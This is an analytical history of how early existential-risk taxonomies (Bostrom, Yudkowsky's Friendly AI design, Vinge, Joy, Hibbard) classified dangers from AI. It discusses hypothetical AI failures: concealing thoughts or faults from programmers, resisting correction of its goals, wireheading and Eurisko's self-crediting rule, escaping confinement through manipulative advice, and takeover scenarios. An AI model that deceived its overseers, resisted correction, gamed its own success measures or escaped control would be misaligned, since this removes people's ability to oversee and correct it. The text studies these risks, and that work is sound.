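# Artificial intelligence in the existential-risk taxonomies of 2001 to 2009

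## What an existential-risk taxonomy is and what came before 2001

An existential-risk taxonomy sorts the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its future. Standard entries include nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of authors drew up the first systematic schemes between 2001 and 2009, when no machine came near the full range of human abilities. All of them included AI, but they disagreed about where to place it and how many ways it could cause a disaster.

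People had long imagined the end of the world, but *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates the study of existential risk as a unified subject to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* treated the separate dangers as one category and classified them. Bostrom had a practical reason to classify them. One way to estimate humanity's chances of survival is to list the specific ways of failing, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one. The total is correct only if the entries do not overlap, because a disaster that appears under two headings is counted twice.

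### Scope, intensity and the definition of existential risk

Bostrom first classifies risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member of that group would be harmed. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, while a terminal harm kills or permanently cripples them. The three scopes and two intensities form a grid of six cells. Bostrom gives an example for each cell except the one for terminal harm to all of humankind, which he marks with an X.

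| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk |

Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension. Other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is likely and if human action can make it much more or less likely.

An existential risk is both global and terminal. In Bostrom's full definition, the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Terminal" therefore covers more than death. Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal harm to a person, and permanent enslavement as a terminal harm to a people. An AI that kept every human being alive but permanently confined would qualify. On Bostrom's account, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan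 or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could eventually recover.

The definition also allows for subjective probability. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because nobody could rule it out at the time. By the same reasoning, the list can include a machine that no one yet knows how to build.

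Bostrom's use of "potential" is contestable. He has in mind posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater capacities than present humans. On his account, humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it lived on in comfort but never reached that stage. Beard and Torres trace this to two moral views behind the paper, a form of utilitarianism on which more happy lives make a better universe, and transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A reader who holds neither view can accept that extinction is a catastrophe and still be untroubled by a future in which humans stay as they are. Earlier writers had mostly worried about extinction and the collapse of civilization, which people can fear without holding either view.

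A neighbouring term, global catastrophic risk, covers serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not it is permanent.

### Sorting by cause, by outcome and by intent

There are at least three ways to sort the risks in the bottom right-hand cell further. In an imaginary accident, a laboratory asks an AI to rid the world's farms of an insect pest. The AI gives no weight to anything except this goal. It designs a virus, the laboratory releases it, and the virus kills the insects and then every human being.

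A taxonomy sorted by cause would list this case as an AI disaster, along with other computer failures. It could also appear on a list of biological dangers, which is the double-counting problem again. A taxonomy sorted by outcome would list it as a sudden extinction, along with an asteroid impact and all-out nuclear war. A taxonomy sorted by intent would list it as an accident, along with a physics experiment that goes wrong.

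The three labels can vary independently. If a terrorist had given the same AI the same task with people as the target, only the intent would change. Only the outcome would change if a few thousand people had survived and their descendants had never rebuilt a technological society.

Beard and Torres call sorting by cause the "etiological approach". It is attractive because anyone who knows the chain of events leading to a disaster can look for a link to break. They add that this works only where the chains are few and simple enough to model. Bostrom sorts risks mainly by outcome, into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but the entries within each class are mostly causes. He also separates some entries by intent, such as deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology (here, self-replicating machines the size of bacteria). *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist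 Milan Ćirković in 2008, has sections on risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Beard and Torres treat this as sorting by cause, but only "nature" really names a cause. The other two headings describe what people meant to do.

Intent is the hardest of the three to determine. Bostrom concedes that accident and design can overlap, as when states keep large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert and so accept a standing risk of accidental war. AI adds the problem of whose intent to count. A machine might kill people as a deliberate step in a plan that it has only because a programmer made a mistake, in which case the machine would intend the killing but the programmer would not.

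### Superintelligence, seed AI, uploads and goals

Superintelligence is one of a few terms that recur in all the schemes. Bostrom defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and how anyone would make it.

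In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He suggests that speed alone might not make up for a difference in quality, since a dog's mind running very fast might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog.

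A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly. Each version is better at making improvements than the last, so a modest first version could in principle lead to superintelligence. Much of the argument about AI risk depends on whether this would take hours or decades.

An upload is a human mind transferred to a computer. In Bostrom's description, the computer emulates the processes in the original brain's neural network, and if the transfer succeeds, the upload keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. An upload could also improve itself repeatedly by running faster, adding hardware or streamlining its architecture, then using the extra intelligence to find the next improvement. Unlike a seed AI, which starts with whatever values its programmers gave it, an upload starts with those of a particular person.

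Those values can be described in terms of supergoals and subgoals. A supergoal is a goal a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues only as a means to another goal. For someone who commutes to earn money to feed a family, commuting and earning money are subgoals, and feeding the family is the supergoal. They will stop commuting if it no longer helps feed the family. In Bostrom's example of confusing the two, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The answer is a subgoal for the person, who wants it because it is useful for something else, but the machine treats it as a supergoal. No other goal outranks it, and more computing power always helps, so without any malice the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

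### Warnings before 2001

The worry that machines might replace humanity is older than the computer. Beard and Torres find the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines in Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin Amongst the Machines*. Some of the twentieth-century writers whom the later taxonomists read described more than one way for AI to end badly. None of them classified those ways, although one passage comes close.

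The statistician Irving John Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965) gave the more famous version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention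 that people ever need to make. Good mentions the danger in that passage only as a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and does not say there why a machine might not be docile or what it would do if it were not.

Vinge thought that Good had understood runaway machine intelligence but ignored its most disturbing consequences. The kind of machine Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and argued that nobody could contain it. A mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to work with, and would come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free. He also argued that built-in rules of conduct strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted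 rivals, and that competition would favour those rivals.

Vinge lists four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He does not classify the risks, and the bad outcomes are scattered through the essay. One is extinction, though Vinge suspects that it may not be the scariest, since the new world might use human-equivalent minds as specialised parts in larger systems. Another is a "rather sinister elite" of enhanced individuals, who would bring the competitive instincts of their evolutionary past. Vinge briefly compares two of the routes here, suggesting that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than enhanced humans.

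There were also proper lists of dangers, in which AI was a minor item. The publisher of *The End of the World* (1996), by the philosopher John Leslie, billed it as the first comprehensive survey of potential catastrophes, though Beard and Torres point out that Isaac Asimov had published a book-length treatment in 1979. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education, reproduces Leslie's whole list of twenty-three numbered entries. Leslie separates the risks people already recognise from those they don't, and divides the unrecognised ones into natural and human in origin. "Disasters connected with computers" is a single entry, between nanotechnology and the failure of some other crucial technology such as agriculture.

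An article Leslie wrote shortly before the book came out is a little more specific, describing three dangers from computers in a few sentences. Computers control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments keep secret. They run information systems that might break down catastrophically. And they may overtake humans within a century, at which point, according to some AI researchers, it might be good if they replaced everyone. The first two dangers don't require intelligent machines, while the third has advocates who would bring it about on purpose. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, however smart they became. If he was right, replacing humanity would leave nobody with a life worth living. Of the three dangers, the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) mentions only replacement.

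Leslie was "inclined to say" that humanity had perhaps a 70 percent chance of surviving the next five centuries. Bracewell complained that Leslie had not reached this figure by combining the probabilities of the separate risks. Without that calculation, a list of risks serves mainly as a reminder of them.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, focused on one danger and was sure of it. Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, predicted that the human reign would soon end and that the future would belong to machines. A passage from his 1998 book, preserved in a mailing-list post by Finney (1999), *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, imagines 2050, with many humans kept as general labourers for rough terrain and awkward spaces. On Bostrom's grid, that outcome would be global and terminal but not extinction. Bostrom cites Warwick's *March of the Machines*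 for the idea that humans will lose a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, and rates its probability as extremely small. Elsewhere in the same paper, he warns of a "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate disasters that would make a watchable film, and gives a battle against robot warriors as one example.

The passage that comes close to a classification is in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* magazine essay by the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose words he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and that either the machines then make their own decisions or humans keep control. In the first case, people drift into dependence because machine-made decisions bring better results, until switching the machines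 off would amount to suicide. This can happen without people handing over power or machines seizing it. In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else. It may exterminate the rest, reduce the birth rate until they die out, or keep them as contented domestic animals.

This division covers every case, since either people or machines make the decisions, but it treats the two branches unevenly. The human branch has three variants, while Kaczynski declines to conjecture about the machine branch on the grounds that no one can guess how such machines would behave. He does not discuss how a machine's goals might go wrong, which is where Yudkowsky and Bostrom would soon do most of their work.

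Joy adds two further routes. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live, though taxes might delay this, perhaps for a long while. Joy also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be human. With Kaczynski's two, that makes at least four routes in one magazine article, presented roughly in the order Joy came across them. Joy groups by technology, putting robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products can copy themselves, so one mistake can multiply. Joy proposed giving up certain kinds of research, which would block all four routes. That may be why Joy never needed to distinguish them.

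## Failures of friendliness in the Singularity Institute's 2001 design document

Anyone who intends to build AI, rather than give up the research, needs to know exactly what might go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work this out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length document that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence launched on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky was a researcher at the institute, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, from the point where it can make real-world plans onward, however advanced it becomes.

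The document is a design manual, so Yudkowsky raises dangers wherever the design needs a defence against them. He labels some of them "FoF", for "Failure of Friendliness". The label appears in five headings in the discussion of goal systems: two on wireheading, and one each on autonomic blindness, the non-malicious mistake and the subgoal stomp. In all five, he assumes that the builders mean well, so a taxonomy sorted by intent would class them as accidents.

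Yudkowsky did not expect all of these failures to happen, but he included the unlikely ones on engineering grounds. A cautious person forecasting a toll bridge's revenue would assume half the expected traffic, but a cautious person designing the bridge would assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The cautious assumptions for Friendly AI are therefore extreme. The AI reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, it has its own nanotechnology, it could probably hide its thoughts, and its programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors. Nobody has the chance to shut down a bad first version. Yudkowsky assumed a very rapid takeoff partly as a safety margin, but he also thought it the most likely course of events.

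### How the goal system is meant to work

Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal in this design. The AI does not weigh it against curiosity or self-improvement, because it values those only as far as it expects them to lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky describes the underlying mathematics in words, which come to this:

D(a) = Σ P(w | a) × Σ dᵢ fᵢ(w)

Here D(a) is the desirability of an action a, and P(w | a) is the probability that the action leads to a world w. Each supergoal i has a weight dᵢ, and fᵢ(w) is the degree to which w fulfils it. The AI takes the action with the highest D(a). The formula has no subgoals. A real mind needs them only because it cannot compute every outcome and has to plan in pieces, and several of the failures come from planning this way.

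One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how an AI should adopt a subgoal and later drop it. An AI that controls a computer monitor wants to make a loud noise. After watching a thunderstorm through a camera and a microphone, it is 80 percent confident that flashes cause noise, and if they do, a flash should work 95 percent of the time. If the noise is worth 100 points, flashing the monitor has an expected value of 76 points, against a penalty of 1 point. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Of a hundred possible worlds, silence fits the 20 in which the idea is false and only 4 of the 80 in which it is true, so the AI's confidence drops to about 17 percent. After a second silence, its confidence falls to 1 percent, and the expected value of flashing is less than the 1-point penalty, so the AI has no reason to continue. A mind that let desirability spread along mere associations would come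 to value the flashes themselves and keep making them.

### Mistakes by an AI that still wants to be Friendly

In a non-malicious mistake, the AI has the right supergoal but pursues it badly. It may have its facts wrong, look too few steps ahead, or keep following a plan after the reason for it has gone. Yudkowsky compares such mistakes to putting on your shoes before your socks, though his main example is an AI that might drop a refrigerator on someone. To avoid that, the AI has to know that heavy objects fall and that blows injure people, and it needs enough computing power to connect the two facts. It also has to realise that dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window deserves more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. Humans recognise dangerous actions almost without effort, but an AI making thousands of small decisions a second might not.

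The proposed safeguard is layered mistake detection. The AI runs local checks that need little computation while it is inventing a plan. To save computing power, it waits until the plan is complete to check whether any step could have large or irreversible effects and so needs a longer look ahead, and then whether those effects would be bad. Yudkowsky calls this an interim solution, because thinking about a danger after making the plan only partly makes up for ignoring it earlier.

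Yudkowsky finds non-malicious mistakes the least frightening kind of failure, because an AI that still wants to be Friendly will trace an error to its source and correct it, making the next one less likely. He also expects a hundred innocent errors before any that affects Friendliness, and dozens of blatant catastrophic failures before one that goes unnoticed. So if the laboratory has never seen a non-malicious mistake cause a catastrophic failure, one has probably never happened.

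That argument is weaker than it looks, because the harmless errors need time to pile up and people need time to notice them, yet the design is supposed to cope with an AI that becomes unstoppable within hours. Yudkowsky himself gives a counterexample, which he calls the Nightmare Scenario. A young self-modifying AI makes an innocent error that flattens its whole goal system, and the programmers miss it. The AI is then too immature to find the fault in its own code but clever enough to conceal it.

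Autonomic blindness is a special case in which an AI makes many small decisions that add up to something it would never choose outright, and no single decision is big enough to trigger a check. For example, an AI that would never decide to wipe one bit in every byte of its memory might still do so through a million decisions, each affecting a 64-kilobyte block. A check for large effects, such as a gigabyte of altered memory, would not detect this. People are mostly immune because they cannot take a thousand actions at once. Yudkowsky's long-term answer is an AI that understands its own workings well enough to notice what it is doing as a whole. Until then, programmers could write code that samples low-level decisions at random and looks for suspicious coincidences. They could also force all real-world actions through a single gateway for inspection, though this might slow the AI badly. Yudkowsky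 estimated that no AI able to harm even one person would fail in this way.

An injunction is a rule for something the AI cannot yet work out, and the AI follows it even when its own judgment disagrees, much as a sensible traveller plans to reach the airport early without recalculating the odds of a traffic jam. An ethical injunction has no exceptions, on the grounds that the AI is more likely to break it wrongly than rightly. The main example is a ban on hiding actions or thoughts from the programmers. A young AI that thinks it has found a good reason for concealment has probably malfunctioned, like a person who feels too altruistic to be corrupted by power.

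Yudkowsky admits that an AI may ignore the injunction once it has stopped wanting to be Friendly, and may not need it before then. The injunction is useful while the AI is still willing to help guard against what it might become. For instance, the AI could agree to write a readable record of its thoughts to storage that it cannot alter, so that any intention to deceive would be recorded before the deception began.

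### The subgoal stomp

In a subgoal stomp, the AI pursues a subgoal so far that it ruins the goal the subgoal was meant to serve. Yudkowsky's example is the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, in which a machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had then proved. Bostrom told a later version of the story in 2002, in a paper that cites Yudkowsky.

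Yudkowsky describes two largely unrelated ways an AI could come to dismantle the solar system. In one, a non-malicious mistake, the AI might have Friendliness as its supergoal but not look far enough ahead to see that its plan would hurt anyone. Even a crude check on how many grams of matter the plan affects would be enough to make the AI think harder, and Yudkowsky argues that any AI able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the problem.

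Alternatively, the programmers might have made the proof a supergoal, which is the mistake in Bostrom's version. Yudkowsky calls this "sheer gibbering stupidity", but adds that subtler versions are among the most common proposals from people who want to control AI. The programmers want someone alive to read the proof, and they do not want the proof enough to kill six billion people, but they leave out both conditions when they copy the goal into the machine as a supergoal. Yudkowsky's remedy is never to turn a human subgoal into an AI's supergoal. If the AI needs to see why something matters, the programmers should give it the whole chain of reasons.

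Greater intelligence has opposite effects in the two cases. A more intelligent AI is less likely to overlook the people in the solar system. But if the proof is its supergoal, the AI has overlooked nothing, and greater intelligence only makes it better at converting the solar system. Yudkowsky's reassurance that mistakes fade as intelligence grows therefore applies to the short-sighted AI but not to the badly instructed one.

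The document also explains why many different errors could end in the same catastrophe. Some subgoals are convergent, meaning that they serve almost any supergoal. Yudkowsky includes the conversion of human bodies into computing material among them. More computing power would help an AI achieve many goals slightly more fully, and an AI whose goals take no account of how matter is currently arranged has no reason to pass up even a tiny gain. He insists that convergent subgoals have no magical power to overrule Friendliness, but they can be used to predict what an AI would do once Friendliness had failed.

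Habituation is related to the subgoal stomp but has no FoF heading of its own. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer asks an AI the time for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. When the programmer asks at 7:13 one day, the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM" because it has got used to starting with a six. Yudkowsky chose an error that no human would make, to keep readers from imagining a machine with human ambitions. He lists habituation, autonomic blindness and wireheading as further possible subgoal stomps, although the last two have their own FoF headings. Because these categories overlap, they would not work as a taxonomy for Bostrom's method of adding up probabilities, which would count some accidents twice.

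### Wireheading

A wireheaded AI values an internal sign of success instead of success itself. Yudkowsky first discusses this as an objection to the whole project. Some people argue that whatever code registers that the AI has achieved a goal must become the AI's real goal. For example, a mind with a counter that goes up each time it achieves something might decide that it really wants a higher count, and consume whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers.

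Yudkowsky makes three replies to the concern that an AI might pursue the sign of success instead of success itself. First, an AI can register success with an ordinary thought and does not need a separate mechanism like human pleasure. Second, if the sign of success could replace success, then a belief about the sign could replace the sign, and it is unclear where this would stop. Third, an AI choosing between futures judges them by its current goals, so it regards a future self with a runaway counter and nothing achieved as broken and tries to prevent that future.

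Only the last of these arguments offers much support. An endless regress shows that the objectors have not thought their theory through, but a real system could get stuck at any level of it. The appeal to present goals is a good argument about an AI that already has goals concerning the outside world and uses them to compare futures, but it has little bearing on a system whose behaviour was shaped by whatever raised its score.

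The second entry on wireheading describes such a system, and it is the only one of the five based on something that had already happened. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One of its rules quickly earned nearly the maximum rating of 999. Lenat's team was excited until it found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, it was one of the first rules that Eurisko deleted. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the program could not change it.

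Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would work for a young AI but fail for a mature one, which could rewrite anything. He wanted the AI instead to believe that any change to its own goal system was potentially dangerous, and to make no change whose consequences it could not predict. This restriction would loosen as its predictions improved. Like a person refusing a lobotomy, the AI would protect its goals because damage to them would get in the way of everything else it wanted.

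Protecting the goals too well causes a different problem. An AI that has three supergoals and is certain of all of them will resist if the programmers try to remove one, because its future self would then work towards only two of the three things it wants now. Yudkowsky's solution is external reference semantics, under which the AI treats its stated goals as its best current description of something outside itself, and accepts that the description could be wrong. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. The AI then has a reason to learn more and to let the programmers correct it. It also has no motive to make the description easier to satisfy, because that would not change what the description refers to.

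### Philosophical crises

Corrections from the programmers are useful only if the AI believes them. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the AI starts out 90 percent sure that an action is Friendly. When a programmer confirms it, the figure rises to 99.86 percent, because the AI thinks that programmers very rarely call an unfriendly action Friendly. But it thinks this because the programmers told it so, and an untrustworthy programmer would say the same thing. If the AI ever acquires an independent reason to distrust the programmers, no amount of reassurance from them can restore its trust.

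Ordinary human error does limited damage. A programmer who is wrong about one question is not necessarily wrong about how to detect errors, so the AI can use some of what it has learned to check the rest. A deliberate lie is much worse, because a programmer who lied about a basic matter may also have lied about how to catch liars. The AI then has reason to suspect every instruction, "right down to the last line of source code". If it catches its makers in such a lie, and then in further lies to cover it up, it may have to discard nearly everything they taught it about its purpose.

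Yudkowsky's main example of a philosophical crisis, in which an AI loses a large part of its basic philosophy at once, is an AI whose stated goals no longer have a justification that it accepts. A crisis can also come from a moral dilemma unlike anything the programmers prepared for. Unlike in the labelled failures, the AI has reasoned properly. A sensible person who followed its reasoning would find no mistake and might end up in a crisis too. Better engineering cannot remove the danger altogether, since a more careful thinker would reach the same point sooner.

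The first precaution is never to lie or exaggerate to the AI. If the programmers claim 99 percent confidence and are right 95 percent of the time, the AI will learn to read "99" as "95". Yudkowsky also proposes wisdom tournaments, in which the AI works out how it would have handled a past problem without the help it was given, then looks for general habits of thought that would have let it solve the problem on its own.

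The most ambitious proposal is causal validity semantics, under which the AI would view its own design as the product of a chain of causes that began with its makers' intentions, and would repair whatever disrupted that chain. If someone means to type "friendly" and a stray keystroke produces "frqendly", the sensible response is to replace the q with an i. The AI would correct a bug in its code or a programmer's muddled idea in the same way. Yudkowsky adds a rule that effects cannot be more valid than their causes, so an AI that concluded that human philosophy was worthless would have to conclude that its own goals, which came from humans, were worthless too.

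He also calls the rule "fundamentally flawed" because it doesn't specify where the chain of justification ends. He concedes that the causal link between humans and the AI gives an arbitrary intelligence no reason to serve human purposes. The safeguard therefore depends on the AI already caring where its goals came from.

### Are Devil's Contract stories anthropomorphic?

Yudkowsky claims that "Devil's Contract" scenarios, in which an AI follows the literal wording of its instructions, are mostly anthropomorphic. Many people worry about such scenarios, which resemble old stories where a person makes a wish and gets exactly what the words say. For example, someone who asks for renewed youth becomes a baby.

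Yudkowsky pictures the possible readings of a wish as a region of space. Readings that fit the spirit of the wish cluster in the middle, and those that fit only the letter lie around the edges. A resentful djinn picks from the edges on purpose. A golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, does so by accident because it does not understand what its master wants, and it polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would have no reason to share the djinn's resentment, which is a product of human evolution, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not be as obtuse as the golem. He adds that people avoid the problem every day. Someone who decides to cross the street does not consider paving it over or spending the rest of their life crossing it.

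This account is convincing for djinns and golems, but it leaves out an AI that fully understands what people meant and has no reason to act on it. Yudkowsky describes such an AI later in the document, in a set of short imaginary conversations. A programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that this is not what "love" meant. The AI understands this, but it also sees that changing its goals would mean fewer copies, so it goes ahead with its plan.

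The later conversations show what it would take to make the AI listen. In one, its higher goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goal system, so it proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. In the next, it has causal validity semantics and agrees to change its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest. It stops to ask what the programmers meant only after they have added better external reference semantics, ethical injunctions and several rounds of wisdom tournaments.

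Understanding what people meant does not by itself give an AI a reason to act on it. The person in the street example is carrying out their own wish, so the example does not contradict this. Yudkowsky likewise says that a mind can be trusted to interpret the wishes it generates itself, and he treats getting an AI to want to learn Friendliness as the one problem unique to his field. His claim holds for an AI that already has that desire. Any other AI could produce much the same outcome as in the old stories, though from a different motive.

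### Hibbard's critique and the argument over regulation

The discussion so far has assumed that the builders have good intentions. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked that assumption in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which he posted to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003. His first and longest objection is that the institute had ignored politics.

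The document's table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment, which was Joy's remedy, with minus signs and selective support with a plus. Hibbard quotes two sentences from the document's case against regulation. According to one, any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". According to the other, there is already a force in favour of Friendliness, because the most advanced projects will have the brightest researchers, who are most likely to solve the problem.

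Hibbard replied that corporations and governments, not researchers, would decide the values of the most powerful AIs, because they would own the five-billion-dollar computers those AIs ran on. They would give the AIs their own values of profit and political and military power. Researchers' good intentions would make little difference, because wealthy organisations could hire the researchers, buy their work or read it in journals. A government might also seize the work, as Hibbard says happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation on these organisations, like the rules on dangerous cars and pollution, with an agency to monitor AI development.

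Yudkowsky's own document undermines the claim about the brightest researchers. Its chapter on evolution warns that projects which breed AI by trial and error might have ten times the money and hardware of their rivals, enough to make up for less able staff. Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the document, *Creating Friendly AI*, makes the general point that computing power can substitute for understanding in building AI, but much less so in making it Friendly. As computers improve, a rich project that poorly understands the problem becomes more likely to finish first. The prediction about Congress is harder to dismiss, because necessary rules can still turn out badly.

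Hibbard also made more technical objections. He found no rigorous standard for terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" in the institute's recommendations, so the programmers or the AI would have to decide what they meant. He argued that the full definition of Friendliness could not help early on, because only a superintelligence could know most of humanity well enough to separate what all people share from what varies between them. Until then, the programmers would choose the values that guided the AI. Hibbard's own remedy, regulation, has the same difficulty, because a regulator would also need clear definitions. He later drafted an enforceable regulation at the institute's request.

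Hibbard also thought that Yudkowsky had based the analysis on too narrow a model of intelligence, one built on Bayesian reasoning, and that learning from reinforcement was just as fundamental. If he was right, wireheading is harder to dismiss, because the best argument that an AI wouldn't wirehead assumes that it compares futures by the goals it already has.

The institute soon followed its 2001 theory with another. A note at the top of Hibbard's page directs readers to another critique, of the institute's "more recent Collective Volition (CV) theory of friendliness". Yudkowsky had allowed for such a change, writing that a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself if a later researcher produced a better document based on a different philosophy.

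None of the five FoF entries covers Hibbard's main objection, that an AI could work exactly as its owners intended and serve them at everyone else's expense. This resembles Kaczynski's scenario of an elite in control of the machines. The 2001 design contains a partial answer, since Yudkowsky wanted the AI to share the aims of an idealised altruist, so that it would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong. But that only helps if the organisation paying for the AI chooses to build it that way, and Hibbard wanted regulation because he expected that most organisations would not.

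## AI among the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks describes a scenario that fits Hibbard's later complaint that AIs would serve their owners. In it, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and remakes the world to suit itself. The paper also describes several other AI disasters, which Bostrom puts in different classes according to what is left of the world afterwards.

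The paper grew out of a talk Bostrom gave in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, which is best known for its interest in nanotechnology. Bostrom announced the written version in a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and pointed out that it gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002. Its origin may help explain why the list of bangs opens with three paragraphs on nanotechnology, while AI gets one short paragraph further down.

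### The four classes

Bostrom took the names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

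Most cases can be classified by asking whether intelligent life survives, whether surviving life ever becomes posthuman, and whether a posthuman outcome is poor from the start or decays later. None of these questions is about the cause, so the same cause can appear in several classes.

Bostrom lists the scenarios within each class in rough order of probability. He says he offers the order of the bangs as a basis for discussion rather than as a firm assertion.

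### Where AI appears

| Place in the paper | What happens | Source of the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Bang, fourth of eleven entries | A badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind | Programmers' mistake |
| Crunch, footnote | A badly programmed superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely | Programmers' mistake |
| Shriek, first entry | One upload becomes superintelligent and shuts everyone else out | The uploaded person |
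| Shriek, second entry | A badly programmed superintelligence takes over | Programmers' mistake |
| Shriek, third entry | A small group rules the world through the first superintelligence | The group's choice |
| Shriek, footnote | Robots of roughly human ability win a conventional war | Not stated |
| Whimper, appendix | Fast-copying minds outcompete those that spend resources on what we value | Competition |

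In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the field's main texts for treating AI as a seemingly uniform cluster of hazards. This is only partly true of Bostrom's 2002 paper. He does not sort his AI scenarios by where the goals come from, but the goals do come from different sources, and each source calls for a different defence.

In Bostrom's bang scenario for AI, the makers of the first superintelligence mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. His example is the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. He ranks three dangers above this one: deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Engineered disease ranks just below it, and asteroids and comets rank tenth.

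For a fuller analysis, Bostrom refers readers to Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9", a draft of the design document that the Singularity Institute launched in June 2001. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, Yudkowsky invited academics and futurists to comment on the draft and hoped to discuss it at a Foresight gathering that weekend, apparently the one where Bostrom spoke. Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list that this version was not the official launch. Bostrom still cited the draft when his paper came out almost nine months after the launch. The two schemes therefore took shape at about the same time and among the same people. Bostrom's entry relies on Yudkowsky's analysis, so it does not independently support that analysis.

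Bostrom's one AI entry among the bangs is an accident, although he covers both malice and accident for nanotechnology and engineered viruses. His definition of a bang includes deliberate destruction, so it would cover someone building a superintelligence in order to kill everyone, but the paper does not describe such a case.

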